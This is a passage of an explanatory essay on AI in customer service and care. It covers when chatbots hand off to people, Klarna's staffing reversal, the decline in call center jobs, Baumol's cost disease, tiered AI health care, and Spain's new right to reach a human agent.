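Even so, timing matters for the handoff rule because *q* can change during the conversation. A person who would fail 4% of customers at the start may fail far more of those who have spent ten minutes arguing with software. The AI therefore has to hand over when it predicts trouble, before the customer's anger makes the trouble obvious.

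Debt collection has a similar problem. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI callers were much less effective than people at getting late borrowers to pay. Bringing in human callers after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later ones. Lenders would see this as a failure, but borrowers who paid their rent first might not.

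Using AI to help staff has limits too. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. According to Wang and colleagues, AI help made replies faster and customers happier in some chats, but worked poorly when the agent had to make up for an earlier failure.

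### Klarna's cuts and partial return

People on both sides of the debate over whether AI can replace service staff often cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company. By 2024 its headcount had fallen from 3,800 to 2,000, which the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed to "natural attrition", according to Gizmodo. The company said its AI handled two-thirds of customer service chats within a month of launch and did the work of 700 agents.

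In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, resulting in "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes his plan for "an Uber-type of setup", in which people log in and work remotely. He hoped this would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through other firms.

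This was a smaller reversal than many headlines suggested. Klarna told Fortune it was "very much still AI-first" and would still not replace employees who left. By early 2026 its AI was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's investor note *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Sacra also reports that Siemiatkowski wanted people for VIP service while the AI handled easy questions.

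Klarna seems to have found that it had set its handoff threshold too high, because some of the losses it ignored damaged its brand. That is evidence against using AI for nearly everything, but it doesn't support returning to the old staffing. The VIP plan also differs from promising everyone a person. It gives a customer a person because she is valuable to the company, whereas the handoff rule does so because the AI is likely to fail and the loss would be large.

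Customers have noticed that cost often determines whether they can reach a person. Datbot cites a Qualtrics survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, which found that nearly one in five who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. That was almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

### Call center jobs

In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimated that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the workforce data company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

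The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it, but Revelio Labs also found that call centers in middle-income countries stalled or shrank while other office work there kept growing, so a general slump in office work doesn't explain the pattern.

The Philippines seems to be an exception. The economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the country's contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. The figures come from the industry's own association and include back-office work as well as calls. Punongbayan says AI could still have displaced workers despite this growth, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

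Both trends can be real. If AI does the easy calls in Ohio, a company may send the remaining ones to Manila, and AI may help it do that. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when they can trade language more easily.

In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, workers who leave call centers rarely move up. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Half take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The International Labour Organization says such entry-level office jobs have been a way into steady work for women and young people in poorer countries.

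### Work that is all hard cases

A call center that uses AI may keep its staff but give them a worse job. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 callers are angry, and an AI resolves 700 of the calm cases. Staff then take the remaining 300 calls, a third of them from angry callers. An agent who takes 30 calls a day goes from three angry callers to ten, or to about seven if the remaining calls take longer and she can only handle 20. If her manager still expects 30, she also won't have enough time for each caller.

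*AI and jobs* describes a field experiment with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers in which an AI chatbot did the routine work and filtered out people who weren't interested. Less skilled agents, left with more difficult customers, worked more slowly and reported stress and lower morale. Highly skilled agents worked as fast as before or faster, and reported more freedom and satisfaction. A company that looks only at the average may not notice that it has made the job worse for less skilled agents.

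Easy calls also help new staff learn. A trainee who has changed 200 customers' addresses knows the software and the tone of a normal conversation before she has to handle an angry caller. Punongbayan suggests paid apprenticeships to replace that practice, since companies will otherwise demand experienced workers while removing the work through which people gain experience.

Alibaba's trial gives some reason for hope, because workers who supervised the AI gave more attention to the chats they still handled themselves. They switched away from those chats less often, finished them slightly faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher. Across all their chats, the AI therefore made service faster with no clear change in quality.

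Wang and colleagues consider whether companies should have specialists who only supervise AI. Specialists might spot frustrated customers sooner, but they would spend all day with customers the AI had failed to help, and could forget how to handle ordinary ones. Mixing supervision with ordinary customer service seems better for the staff, and could be better for customers too if the company pays for quality in the chats staff take over from the AI as well as in the rest.

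### Why human care gets relatively more expensive

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or fewer people would become musicians. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it applies to any work in which people's time is the product.

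Say a factory worker and a care worker each earn $20 an hour, and the factory worker makes ten lamps in that time. A lamp costs $2 in labor, so an hour of care costs as much as ten lamps. Machines then double the factory's output per worker, and pay doubles to $40, so a lamp still costs $2 in labor. The care home has to pay $40 as well, or its staff will leave for the factory. An hour of the same care now costs as much as 20 lamps.

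Society can still afford care in the example, because an hour of care still costs an hour's pay. Care becomes harder to afford for people whose incomes haven't risen, such as pensioners on fixed incomes, and for governments whose tax revenue hasn't kept up.

AI could also undermine Baumol's assumption that workers in automated industries share in the gains and that care homes therefore have to compete for staff. If AI instead pushes people out of call centers and offices into lower-paid work, more of them may apply to care homes, and wages there could stagnate. Human care would then be cheaper, but care workers would earn less than they otherwise would have.

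A care home could also try to avoid the cost disease by using robots. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes. They used regional differences in robot subsidies to separate the effect of the robots from that of good management. The robots mostly helped staff lift, move or monitor residents. Homes that adopted them employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the economists thought might reflect a lighter workload. In later work on Japanese homes, they found that robot adoption was associated with less use of restraints and fewer pressure sores.

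These robots seem to have eased the staff shortage without replacing staff. That is good news for residents, and it weakens the fear that any robot will leave a home without human staff. But the homes were still subject to the cost disease, since they kept paying people for their time. A robot that could wash and dress a resident by itself would give managers the option of employing fewer people, which these machines didn't.

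### Basic care from AI, human care at extra cost

Robert Wachter expects health care to split into tiers. He told Tradeoffs that the basic tier, like coach on an airplane, would be safe, generally effective and convenient but "not that personal", with AI providing much of the care. People who could afford it would pay for human care, directly or through a better insurance plan. He gives the example of a psychiatrist at $300 an hour and a "GPT psychiatrist" at $20 a month. An hour a week with the psychiatrist would cost $15,600 a year, 65 times as much as the AI.

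Wachter doesn't see "anything super wrong" with this, because the current system already has tiers. Americans without good insurance often can't see a primary care doctor or a cardiologist, and end up in the emergency room. Decent care from an AI is a large gain for them.

The gain is smaller for patients who already have a doctor. Of 100 people on low incomes, perhaps 60 have no regular doctor and 40 do. A basic AI service helps the 60. But if the insurer then stops paying for the other 40 to see their doctors, they lose that care, and the insurer can still say that everyone is covered. The value of the new tier depends heavily on whether it adds to human care or replaces it.

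Wachter also suggests that those who pay more might get "no greater clinical outcomes". Equal results are possible, but neither side of the medical dispute really predicts them. If doctors notice things that the AI misses, the poor will get worse medicine as well as less company. If Ezekiel Emanuel is right that doctors will make AI's decisions worse, the rich will pay extra for less accurate care.

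Patients might object to a system in which only the well-off meet a person, even if the results were equal. Robert Sparrow's argument about respect applies here. A woman who hears from software that her cancer has returned, while a richer patient hears it from a doctor, may feel that her news mattered less. Legislators and hospital executives would also be slow to notice when the AI tier got worse, because they would mostly use human care themselves.

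I would not give up the first gain to avoid this loss, 
and a health service may not have to.

If an AI handles the routine visits, doctors have more time for everyone else, and the service can give out that time by need instead of price. A clinic with 1,000 hours of doctors' time for 3,000 patients can give each 20 minutes a year. If the AI can look after 2,000 of them, the other 1,000 can have an hour each, whatever they earn. Bill Gates's idea of reserving certain work for people could support this if it guaranteed that every patient would hear the worst news from a person. But somebody has to pay for those hours, and a clinic that earns more from private patients has a reason to sell them the time instead.

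### A right to reach a person

A legal right to speak to a person addresses the flaw in the handoff rule directly. It lets the customer, who knows what she stands to lose, decide whether she needs a person, rather than leaving that decision to the company, which knows what a member of staff costs.

Spain has gone furthest. Its Law 10/2025 covers companies that provide basic services, such as energy, water, transport, post, phones and banking, as well as large companies in other industries, according to the text in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025). Banks and phone companies follow the rules for their own industries first. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026) sets out the main duties:

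- a company may not use answering machines or similar systems as its only customer service;
- a caller who asks for a person must get one, within three minutes in 95% of cases on average;
- a caller who is unhappy with the operator can ask for a supervisor.

Companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt, as Salvador (2026), in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, notes.

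The three-minute standard prevents companies from using the easiest evasion, making callers wait an hour for a person. Some customers will ask for a person when the AI would have done just as well, and everyone will pay slightly higher prices as a result. The right also does little for a caller who is owed a refund if neither the person who answers nor the supervisor can issue it.

The European Union has no general right to reach a person in customer service, but it has narrower rights. Its rules on financial services sold at a distance let a consumer dealing with a chatbot ask for a person before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterward. Its data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as a company's refusal of a loan.

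The United States has no general federal right to reach a person either. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill, as introduced in 2025, would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer callers to a person in the country if they ask. The Straits Times lists it with proposals from the Federal Communications Commission to bring call centers back to the United States, and Punongbayan warns that the prospect of such rules could already be discouraging expansion in the Philippines. The bill aims both to help customers reach a person and to keep the jobs in America, though a customer with a missing refund may care only about reaching a person.

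Spain can impose its rule on companies at fairly low cost, because a call costs them only about $6 more when a person answers. An hour with Wachter's psychiatrist costs $300, so a similar right to human care would need public money and enough psychiatrists to provide it.
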